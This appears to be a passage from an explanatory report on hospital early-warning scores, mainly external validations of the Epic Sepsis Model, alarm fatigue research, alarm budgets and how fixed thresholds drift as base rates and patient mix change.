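| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The base rate was 4.9%. In the last row, then, an alarm left the chance of sepsis about where it had been.

The AUROC varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 with scores from before the first blood culture and 0.61 with scores from before the first intravenous fluids, almost the same as in the second row. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

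Label leakage probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and a longer period gives more chances of a high score. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. That difference would make the second and third AUROCs look worse, and may explain why the third fell below chance. It would make the first AUROC look better, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. Earlier scores were also based on less data. Kamran and colleagues adjusted for the number of orders in secondary analyses, but the figures in the table don't include that adjustment.

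The timing was no better in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits there during 2023. Counting sepsis at any time in the visit or the hospital stay that followed, version 1 had a PPV of 31%, far higher than at Michigan. But in half of the cases it correctly flagged, the alarm came after sepsis had begun. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours of the alarm, the PPV fell to 7.6% and the sensitivity to 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes. Some of the delay may have occurred because the warning appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart.

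### Why hospitals get different results

In *Factors Associated With Variability* (2023), Lyons and colleagues compared how version 1 performed at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers thought that sepsis might be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions, and suggested that the score could be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

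The results from Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. Emergency departments sent home 68% of the patients in that study, and few of them had sepsis. A model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis, and every such pair raises the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

A hospital could raise a score's AUROC by including more obviously well patients in the evaluation, but the score would be no better at picking out sepsis on the wards, where doctors need help. With the same model, a hospital with sicker patients can have a lower AUROC than its neighbour but a higher PPV, because more of its patients have sepsis.

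### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses gradient boosting, like eCARTv5, and defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. In May 2025, Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 78 health care organizations used version 2 and 125 used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's figures for that August, when 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. The paper gives no hospital count for version 1. The older studies therefore still describe an alarm that many hospitals use.

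Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each site had retrained the sepsis model before switching it on. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
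| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| NNE, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

(The last row counts every score at or above the threshold. The other performance figures count each patient's encounter once.)

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1, which the sites kept running in the background, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Both versions were tested on the same patients using the same definition, so the improvement cannot be due to an easier test.

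Retraining did not put the sites' scores on a common scale. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. The differences in PPV follow from Bayes' rule. An alarm multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and by only 5 at OHSU, but OHSU still had the higher PPV because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

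The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the patients who most need help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

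Version 2 depends much less than version 1 on signs that staff suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, the model was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

Dutta and colleagues also concluded that the model did not get significantly worse when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. In their Sepsis-3 results, cutting off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This exception could matter because lactate was the most common first sign of suspicion in Kamran and colleagues' study.

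A live alarm can also help make its own prediction come true. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, and the alarm may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after version 2 went live, which is somewhat reassuring, although all four sites had already been using alarms from version 1. Better evidence comes from Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC was still 0.89 with the scores hidden from clinicians.

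Calibration remains weak. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 5 percentage points for Sepsis-3, larger than the base rate of 2.9%. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, the PPV never rose above 50%, so a hospital could not make most of its alarms true by raising the threshold.

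### Counting patients or counting scores

Version 2 scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. As with NEWS at Yale, its measured performance depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, evaluated the model at both levels with the same data. The data covered 31,951 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The hospitals were running the general version of the model without local retraining, and staff could not see the scores. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

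For the per-patient count, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. For the per-prediction count, they started two hours after admission and, every hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

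A patient whose score stays above the threshold for the two days before sepsis begins shows why the counts differ so much. The patient has 192 scores in that time, and only the last 32 fall within the final eight hours. The per-patient method records one true alarm and no false ones, while counting each score separately gives 32 true alarms and 160 false ones. A nurse answering these alarms would have found no sepsis for the first day and a half.

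Differences in length of stay can further inflate the score's measured performance. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with it, so most of the patients who could produce a false alarm left before they had much chance to. Tuttle and colleagues regard the resulting overestimate as a systematic bias. But the direction of the bias depends on how long each group is observed, and in Kamran and colleagues' study of Michigan inpatients, the per-patient method probably made the model look worse.

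The other studies of version 2 found a much smaller drop.

| Study | Model | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction | Time allowed for sepsis to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 12 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | Retrained locally | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | General version | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |

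Local retraining may explain some of the gap, and Tuttle and colleagues expect it would improve their results, but their averaging method may explain more. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. An AUROC calculated from all the scores at once also compares a patient in the first hour with one on the third day. Those comparisons tend to be easier because both sepsis and high scores are concentrated near the start of the stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, and 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores.

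If this is the reason, both figures could be right. The higher one measures how well the score identifies risk across a whole hospital at a random moment, among both new arrivals and long-stay patients. The lower one measures how well it separates patients who arrived at the same time, which is closer to the choice a ward nurse faces.

The studies agree much more closely on PPV than on how well version 2 ranks patients, as measured by AUROC. Wong and colleagues found per-prediction PPVs of 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours and 2% to 4% for sepsis within four hours, and the Tufts figure of 4% is similar. In all of the studies, sepsis did not soon follow the great majority of threshold crossings.

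A hospital doesn't have to sound an alarm every time a score crosses its threshold. Wong and colleagues found one case of sepsis for every 4 to 8 crossings when they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. That rate may be tolerable for putting patients on a watchlist, but it is less useful for deciding who needs a doctor now.

Many hospitals also mute a patient's alarms for several hours after each one. In the two-day example, muting for eight hours would reduce 192 crossings to six alarms, with at most one in the last eight hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues simulated this rule and found that it greatly reduced the number of alarms, but the PPV stayed low.

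At Tufts the same rule lowered the per-prediction AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who will develop sepsis often have false alarms earlier in their stay. If an early alarm starts the eight-hour silence and the patient deteriorates an hour later, no new alarm sounds. The result comes from one health system and was unstable from hour to hour. The AUROC also doesn't count any benefit from a nurse answering the early alarm, finding nothing definite and deciding to watch the patient more closely. Still, a hospital that mutes alarms should evaluate the muted system, because it may be less accurate than the underlying score.

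### How other scores compare

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside validations of several Epic models in a review published in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the review covered 22 studies of 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.62 for the missed-appointment model, 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for the unplanned readmission model, 0.76 for the end-of-life index and 0.79 for the Epic Deterioration Index. The averages were consistently below Epic's own figures, and three of them, including the one for sepsis, fell outside Epic's confidence intervals.

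Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had since done well in four health systems. This is a reasonable answer for sepsis, since the review's search ended in August 2025, before the large 2026 validations. The averages also combine studies with quite different patients and methods, so they are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

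Head-to-head studies avoid that problem by running several scores on the same patients. In the Yale data described earlier, Edelson and colleagues compared six scores for general deterioration. NEWS, despite its simplicity, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index and another commercial product, the Rothman Index. In relative terms, the PPV of NEWS was at least 20% higher than the Epic index's, and eCART's was more than 60% higher than the Epic index's. At their high-risk thresholds, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, NEWS eight hours and eCART eleven. Edelson's stake in eCART has little bearing on the finding that NEWS outperformed the Epic index.

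A more accurate model still produces many false alarms. Churpek and colleagues calculated four scores at almost 133 million points in past patients' records. The AUROC was 0.834 for eCARTv5, 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS, an older hand-calculated score. At its high-risk threshold, eCARTv5 detected 38.6% of the deteriorations, and 14.2% of its alarms were true (the PPV). At the moderate threshold, it detected 51.8%, but only 9% of its alarms were true.

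*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a comparison of Epic's model with simple checklists, using 2019 and 2020 data. Epic's model was more accurate at its highest thresholds, but it missed a larger share of true cases and warned later. Wong and colleagues say that version 2 generally performs below the published results for newer sepsis models, including Duke University's Sepsis Watch. Those results come from different patients, so they cannot show that Sepsis Watch would do better at the same hospital.

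A high PPV is harder to achieve in children because sepsis is so rare among them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined an alarm for nurses in two paediatric emergency departments. After the alarm went live, there were 1,114 sepsis cases in 331,061 visits, a base rate of 0.34%. The model's accuracy was well below what the vendor had reported. At that base rate, even an alarm that multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15, as MetroHealth's did, would have a PPV of only 5%. A PPV of 50% would require multiplying the odds by almost 300.

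## Alarm fatigue: what it is, what causes it and how it is measured

Alarm fatigue is a decline in how quickly or how often people respond to alarms after exposure to many of them, especially false ones. If an alarm has a PPV of 5%, a nurse who responds to it will see 19 patients who are fine for every one who is in trouble. After enough of these visits, the nurse may respond more slowly or stop responding.

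*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that brought alarm fatigue to public attention in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms.

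Such incidents are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They leave out missed alarms that did no harm, and an investigator who knows that the patient died can easily blame fatigue for any unanswered alarm. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) noted that few data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, despite its reputation as a major threat to patients.

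### Burden, overrides and response

Alarm burden is the number of alarms that reach the staff. It is easy to measure because monitors can log every alarm. Drew and colleagues recorded all the alarms in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2.56 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

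Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with weak electrical signals from the heart accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the figure might have been quite different in another month. The researchers did not measure how nurses responded, so their results show a heavy alarm burden but not whether it caused fatigue.

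An override is a single decision to dismiss an alert without doing what it recommends. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96% among clinicians using prescribing and similar systems. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because many overrides are correct. For example, Drew and colleagues show a heart tracing that looks like a dangerous rhythm but probably came from a patient brushing their teeth. A nurse who can see the toothbrush is right to ignore the alarm. Ignoring an alarm when the evidence shows that responding would do more harm than good is called justified disregard.

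To detect fatigue itself, researchers have to compare how people respond to similar alarms after different amounts of exposure. Some film the ward and time how long a nurse takes to reach the patient. Others use the monitor's record of when someone confirmed the alarm, which is easier to collect but shows only that someone pressed a button. Interviews provide staff's own explanations of how they respond. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of the hospital's ineffective electronic alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there", although a log of the same person's overrides might suggest severe fatigue.

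### Why response might fall

The simplest explanation is learned discounting, in which staff learn from experience what share of alarms are true (the PPV) and adjust their response accordingly. Psychologists including Shlomo Breznitz and James Bliss studied this "cry wolf" effect in experiments. Bonafide and colleagues summarise that research as showing that people exposed to a high rate of false alarms quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. Some may be matching probabilities, which means that if 30% of alarms are true, they respond to about 30% of all alarms.

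Desensitization develops over time, as staff get used to an alarm and pay less attention to it, even if it remains just as accurate. Overload depends on the number of alarms per hour. When there are more than staff can handle at once, some have to wait, whether they are true or false.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a hospital changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

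| Change | Learned discounting | Desensitization | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher PPV, same number of alarms | Response improves | No change | No change |
| More alarms per hour, same PPV | No change | Response falls gradually | Response falls at once |
| Same alarms, several months later | No change once staff know the PPV | Response falls | No change |

Hospitals rarely change the positive predictive value (PPV) of alarms without also changing the number of alarms. Removing half of the false alarms, for example, raises the PPV and lowers the number. If staff then responded better, the improvement would be consistent with both learned discounting and overload as explanations of alarm fatigue.

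The table covers only what people do when an alarm sounds. Joachim Meyer calls acting on an alarm compliance, and relaxing when it is silent reliance. In the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, the 1,164 false alarms would mainly weaken compliance, and the 120 missed patients would mainly weaken reliance if staff found out about them. A nurse who has stopped answering the alarm may still assume that patients without one are fine and visit them less often. That combination could be worse than having no alarm, and a study of response times would measure only the loss of compliance, not the continued reliance.

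### What studies of hospital staff have found

Bonafide and colleagues later filmed 551 hours of 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical ward in Philadelphia. HealthDay reports that 11,745 alarms sounded and that almost all of them were valid, but only 50 were critical. Nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms went unanswered for 10.4 minutes or more. The alarms nearly always reflected the child's vital signs accurately but rarely meant that the child needed help. For this reason, Bonafide and his co-authors had avoided the words "true" and "false" in their 2015 paper and written of "nonactionable" alarms.

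Most of the patterns in the films fit more than one explanation. Nurses responded to alarms slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, which could reflect desensitization, learned discounting or ordinary tiredness. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, as would be expected from either desensitization or learned discounting. Nurses with only one patient responded faster than those with several, which fits overload, but they may also have been closer to the room.

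HealthDay reports that children whose earlier alarms had required treatment got faster responses to later ones. This is the best evidence for learned discounting, but those children were probably sicker, and their nurses would have known it. The median response took about 12 minutes when a family member was at the bedside and six when nobody was there. The slower response looks more like justified disregard than fatigue, since a parent can call for help. In Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, Bonafide says that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter.

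Data from three Swedish emergency departments give some support for overload as a cause. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months, about 85% of them for technical faults such as a loose sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms about patients and 132 seconds to confirm the less serious ones. The median rose by one second with every 4.8 additional alarms per hour for the less serious alarms, and with every 128 for the most serious.

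Staff apparently kept answering the urgent alarms when the department was busy and let the others wait, which is sensible triage. But one nurse interviewed for the study compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Johansson and colleagues did not know how many of the alarms were true or how many each nurse had heard, so they could not test whether nurses had learned to discount them.

Ancker and colleagues studied written alerts rather than bedside alarms. Between 2010 and 2013, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received 1.27 million reminders, about vaccines and screening for example, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug warnings. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders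 that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are a small sample, however, and the paper cites a contrary study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

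Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results support "cognitive overload" and not desensitization. Their definition of overload includes uninformative alerts, so it combines two of the explanations in the table. Acceptance fell as reminders per visit increased, which supports overload. It also fell as repeats increased, which supports learned discounting, because a repeat probably gives the clinician no new information. Another result fits overload less well: clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains this.

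Low acceptance could also lead to more reminders, rather than result from them. If a clinician ignores a vaccine reminder, the patient still needs the vaccine, so the reminder will probably come back at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders, for whatever reason, would then see more reminders per visit and more repeats. A comparison between clinicians cannot rule this out.

Studies that compare responses before and after a hospital removes some alerts have a different problem, because the override rate can fall even if staff treat the remaining alerts exactly as before. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Less fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the removal alone. Suppose the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital retired 50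 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

Recent reviews have found little evidence to settle the matter. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors outside intensive care. It found fairly mature evidence on detecting abnormal vital signs, but many studies did not fully report how the alarms were set and how staff responded. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies without assessing their quality and identified alarm overload as one of the recurring difficulties.

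The studies in Philadelphia, Sweden and New York were observational, so the researchers didn't control how many alarms the staff received or how many were true. Psychologists have controlled both in the laboratory, but their participants didn't put a patient at risk by ignoring an alarm.

### Fatigue or correct inference?

Suppose only 2% of the alarms a nurse skips are true. This figure is realistic, since *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that as few as 1% of alarms on children's wards are clinically important.

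Whether the nurse is right to skip these alarms depends on p*. At the earlier figure of 10%, nine needless visits are acceptable for each needed one. Answering these alarms would mean 49 needless visits for each needed one, so the nurse is right to skip them, and the hospital was wrong to set a threshold that triggers alarms not worth answering. But if responding takes only a glance through the door and the danger is cardiac arrest, p* could easily be below 2%, and the nurse should look. Even when skipping is right, about one patient in trouble will go without help for every 50 of these alarms the nurse skips.

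Learned discounting can lead to bad decisions even when the nurse has estimated the PPV correctly. Suppose staff at the hypothetical hospital match probabilities and answer a random 13.4% of their 1,344 alarms. The score has flagged 180 patients who are in trouble, and the staff find 24 of them in 180 visits. With p* at 10%, the net benefit is about 7 per 10,000 patients, compared with 51 for answering every alarm. When alarms all look alike, staff do best to answer all of them if the PPV is above p* and none if it is below. Answering only some makes sense when staff can tell which alarms are more likely to be true.

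Nurses can often tell which kinds of alarm are more likely to be true. In the San Francisco units, 68% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were true, compared with only 3% of the alarms for an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who runs to fibrillation alarms and ignores slow-rhythm alarms is using the evidence well. But if hundreds of false slow-rhythm alarms also make the nurse slower to answer fibrillation alarms, the fatigue is harmful, because the fibrillation alarms are just as accurate as before.

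An experiment could separate the effects of PPV and alarm volume by keeping the PPV the same and varying the volume. In a simulated ward, researchers might give some nurses 5 alarms per shift and others 50, with 2% of the alarms true in both groups. If nurses skip alarms only because so few are true, both groups should skip the same share. If the nurses who hear 50 skip a larger share, volume also has an effect. Adding two groups with a PPV of 20% would show how much PPV matters, and comparing early and late shifts would test for desensitization.

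A nurse who hears 5 alarms per shift would hear a true one only once in ten shifts, and so would take much longer to learn the PPV than a nurse who hears 50. The researchers should therefore tell every nurse the PPV at the start. They could also add a rare alarm with its own sound that is nearly always true. If nurses in the 50-alarm group were slower to answer that alarm, correct inference from its PPV could not explain the delay.

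### Muting, waiting and budgeting

The best remedy for alarm fatigue depends on its cause. If staff are overloaded, fewer alarms will help even if the remaining ones are no more accurate. If they have learned that the alarm is usually false, they will have no reason to respond faster until its positive predictive value (PPV) improves.

After each alarm, a refractory period mutes further alarms for the same patient for a fixed time. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, used past records from a children's intensive care unit to simulate refractory periods of 12 and 24 hours. With hourly scores and a 12-hour refractory period, their score would have set off about 10 alarms per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. For 80% of deteriorations, at least one alarm would have sounded in the preceding 24 hours.

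They also show how the NNE can hide repeated alarms when each admission is counted only once. At a threshold where both tools detected the same share of deteriorations, the unit's existing warning tool had an NNE of 9.4 and their new score had an NNE of 6.0, a ratio of about 1.6. But the existing tool set off more than three times as many alarms per patient per day.

Muting reduces the number of alarms but cannot make them more accurate, because it adds no information about the patient. In the earlier two-day sepsis example, one alarm in six is true without muting, and muting does not improve that proportion. It can also silence the alarm that a patient most needs, as may have happened at Tufts. This harm would rarely show up in Mehta and colleagues' simulation, which counts an alarm 20 hours before a deterioration as a success even if nothing sounds afterwards.

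A persistence rule delays the alarm until the abnormal reading has lasted for a set time. The delay adds information, so it can raise the PPV. In one cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart tracing that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The diagnostic criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but only 9% of the alarms lasted longer than that. A one-minute delay would have removed the other 91% and kept those that could meet the criterion.

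The delay is more dangerous when the condition can kill quickly. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, after leaving out one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more. A 30-second delay would have removed the other 156 alarms, but staff would have lost half a minute in each of the 12 longer episodes, all of which were life-threatening.

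Hospitals can also misjudge which alarms are safe to delay. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The log did not record whether the babies had recovered on their own or after a nurse repositioned them or gave them more oxygen. If nurses had helped, delaying the alarms would have removed a useful prompt.

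An alarm budget is the number of alarms staff agree they can answer, and the hospital then chooses the threshold that produces that number. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, recommend setting the budget before anyone trains the model. In their example, a 20-bed unit scores every patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of scores set off an alarm, staff get six alarms a day, and at a PPV of 20% about five of those are needless. If staff will accept only two alarms a day, the unit can flag at most 2/120, or 1.7%, of scores. If staff also want at least one alarm in three to be useful, the PPV must be at least 33%. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these figures are illustrative and that each unit should set its own according to its staffing and the consequences of a missed deterioration.

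To meet the budget, the unit can look at its past scores and put the threshold where only the top 1.7% reach it. The budget then limits how many deteriorations the alarm can catch:

sensitivity = alarm rate × PPV / base rate

If 1% of scores precede a deterioration, roughly the rate at Yale, an alarm rate of 1.7% and a PPV of 33% give a sensitivity of 56%. But to reach that PPV, an alarm would have to multiply the odds of deterioration by about 50, and eCARTv5 multiplied them by 19 at Yale at a similar sensitivity. With a PPV of 20%, the same two alarms a day would catch only a third of the deteriorations.

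If the budget puts the threshold above p*, staff will not have time to visit some patients whose risk justifies a visit. If the budget puts it below p*, the unit should raise the threshold to p* and have fewer alarms than the budget allows, because the extra visits would do more harm than good.

A limit on how often alarms sound should cover all the alarms that the same people receive. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, built scores for nine symptoms that can worsen after cancer treatment. They first set each alarm to sound before 10% of treatments, a rate that the oncologists on the team considered manageable. At least one of the nine alarms would have sounded before 35.7% of treatments.

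The researchers tried two ways of reducing the total to 10%. Dividing the alarms equally among the nine symptoms gave each an alarm rate of about 1.1%, which raised the PPV but lowered the sensitivity. Applying a single risk threshold of 41% raised the PPV for seven symptoms but produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety, the two that worsened least often.

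## Why a fixed threshold changes its meaning

A hospital has to use past records to match its threshold to an alarm budget or to p*. Threshold drift is a later change in alarm volume, PPV or missed cases that occurs because patients, practice or data have changed, while the score's formula and the threshold stay the same.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and over time. The table lists the main changes that can alter an alarm's results.

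| What changes | Example | Typical effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | A condition becomes rarer among all kinds of patients | PPV falls, but alarm volume hardly moves |
| Mix of patients | The hospital starts scoring a healthier group | PPV falls, though the predicted risks may still be right |
| Measurement or coding | A new laboratory machine gives higher readings | Alarm volume changes although the patients are the same |
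| Link between signs and outcome | Better surgery makes the same signs less dangerous | The score overestimates risk |
| Treatment prompted by the alarm | Staff treat flagged patients in time | True alarms look false |
| The threshold itself | A committee raises it from 6 to 8 | Fewer alarms and more missed cases |

In the last row, the threshold itself changes, which isn't drift. But it looks like drift in the alarm log, so a hospital needs to record the date of every reset.

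In February 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center began applying its score for suicidal behaviour to a much broader population. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports that the new mix of patients raised the median monthly NNE from 19 to 136. Among the original kind of patient, it was only 22.

The way data are collected can affect a model's output even when it seems unrelated to the disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and history, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. If a hospital used such a model, buying a new scanner could change its alarms.

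### When the base rate falls

Suppose a hospital uses the score from the first section, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, and the base rate there falls from 6% to 2%.

| Per 10,000 patients | Base rate 6% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 360 | 120 |
| False alarms | 1,128 | 1,176 |
| All alarms | 1,488 | 1,296 |
| PPV | 24% | 9% |
| NNE | 4.1 | 10.8 |

Staff get only 13% fewer alarms, but they now have to check about 11 to find one patient in trouble, up from four.

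If the score is a probability, the number on the screen also becomes wrong. The correction is

new odds = displayed odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Now that the base rate has fallen from 6% to 2%, a patient with a displayed risk of 30% has an actual risk of about 12%. The base-rate odds have fallen from 6/94 to 2/98, or to 0.32 of their old value. Multiplying the displayed odds of 0.429 by 0.32 gives new odds of 0.137, which is a risk of about 12%.

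The error matters most near the threshold. If p* is 10%, the hospital accepted nine false alarms for each true one among patients who just reach the threshold. A displayed 10% now means a risk of 3.4%, or 28 false alarms for each true one. To restore the ratio it accepted, the hospital would have to raise the threshold to a displayed risk of 26%.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. It replaces the base-rate odds but keeps each score's likelihood ratio, so it assumes that scores have the same distribution as before, both among patients who will have the outcome and among those who won't.

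That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the base rate fell because the hospital now admits younger patients, and the score already takes age into account. Patients with a displayed risk of 30% may still have a 30% risk. Applying the correction would then make a correct score wrong and could move patients who need help below the threshold. The average predicted risk helps distinguish the two situations. If it has also fallen to 2%, the score already reflects the change in patients, but if it is still well above 2%, the score needs correcting.

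### The COVID-19 alarm surge

The largest study of alarm volume during a sudden change covers version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alarms at a threshold of 6 in four health systems, with at most one alarm per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

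| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alarms per day | Share of patients with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alarms rose by 43% between the week beginning 21 days before the first COVID-19 case and the week beginning 21 days after it. The University of Michigan paused its alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported too many alarms.

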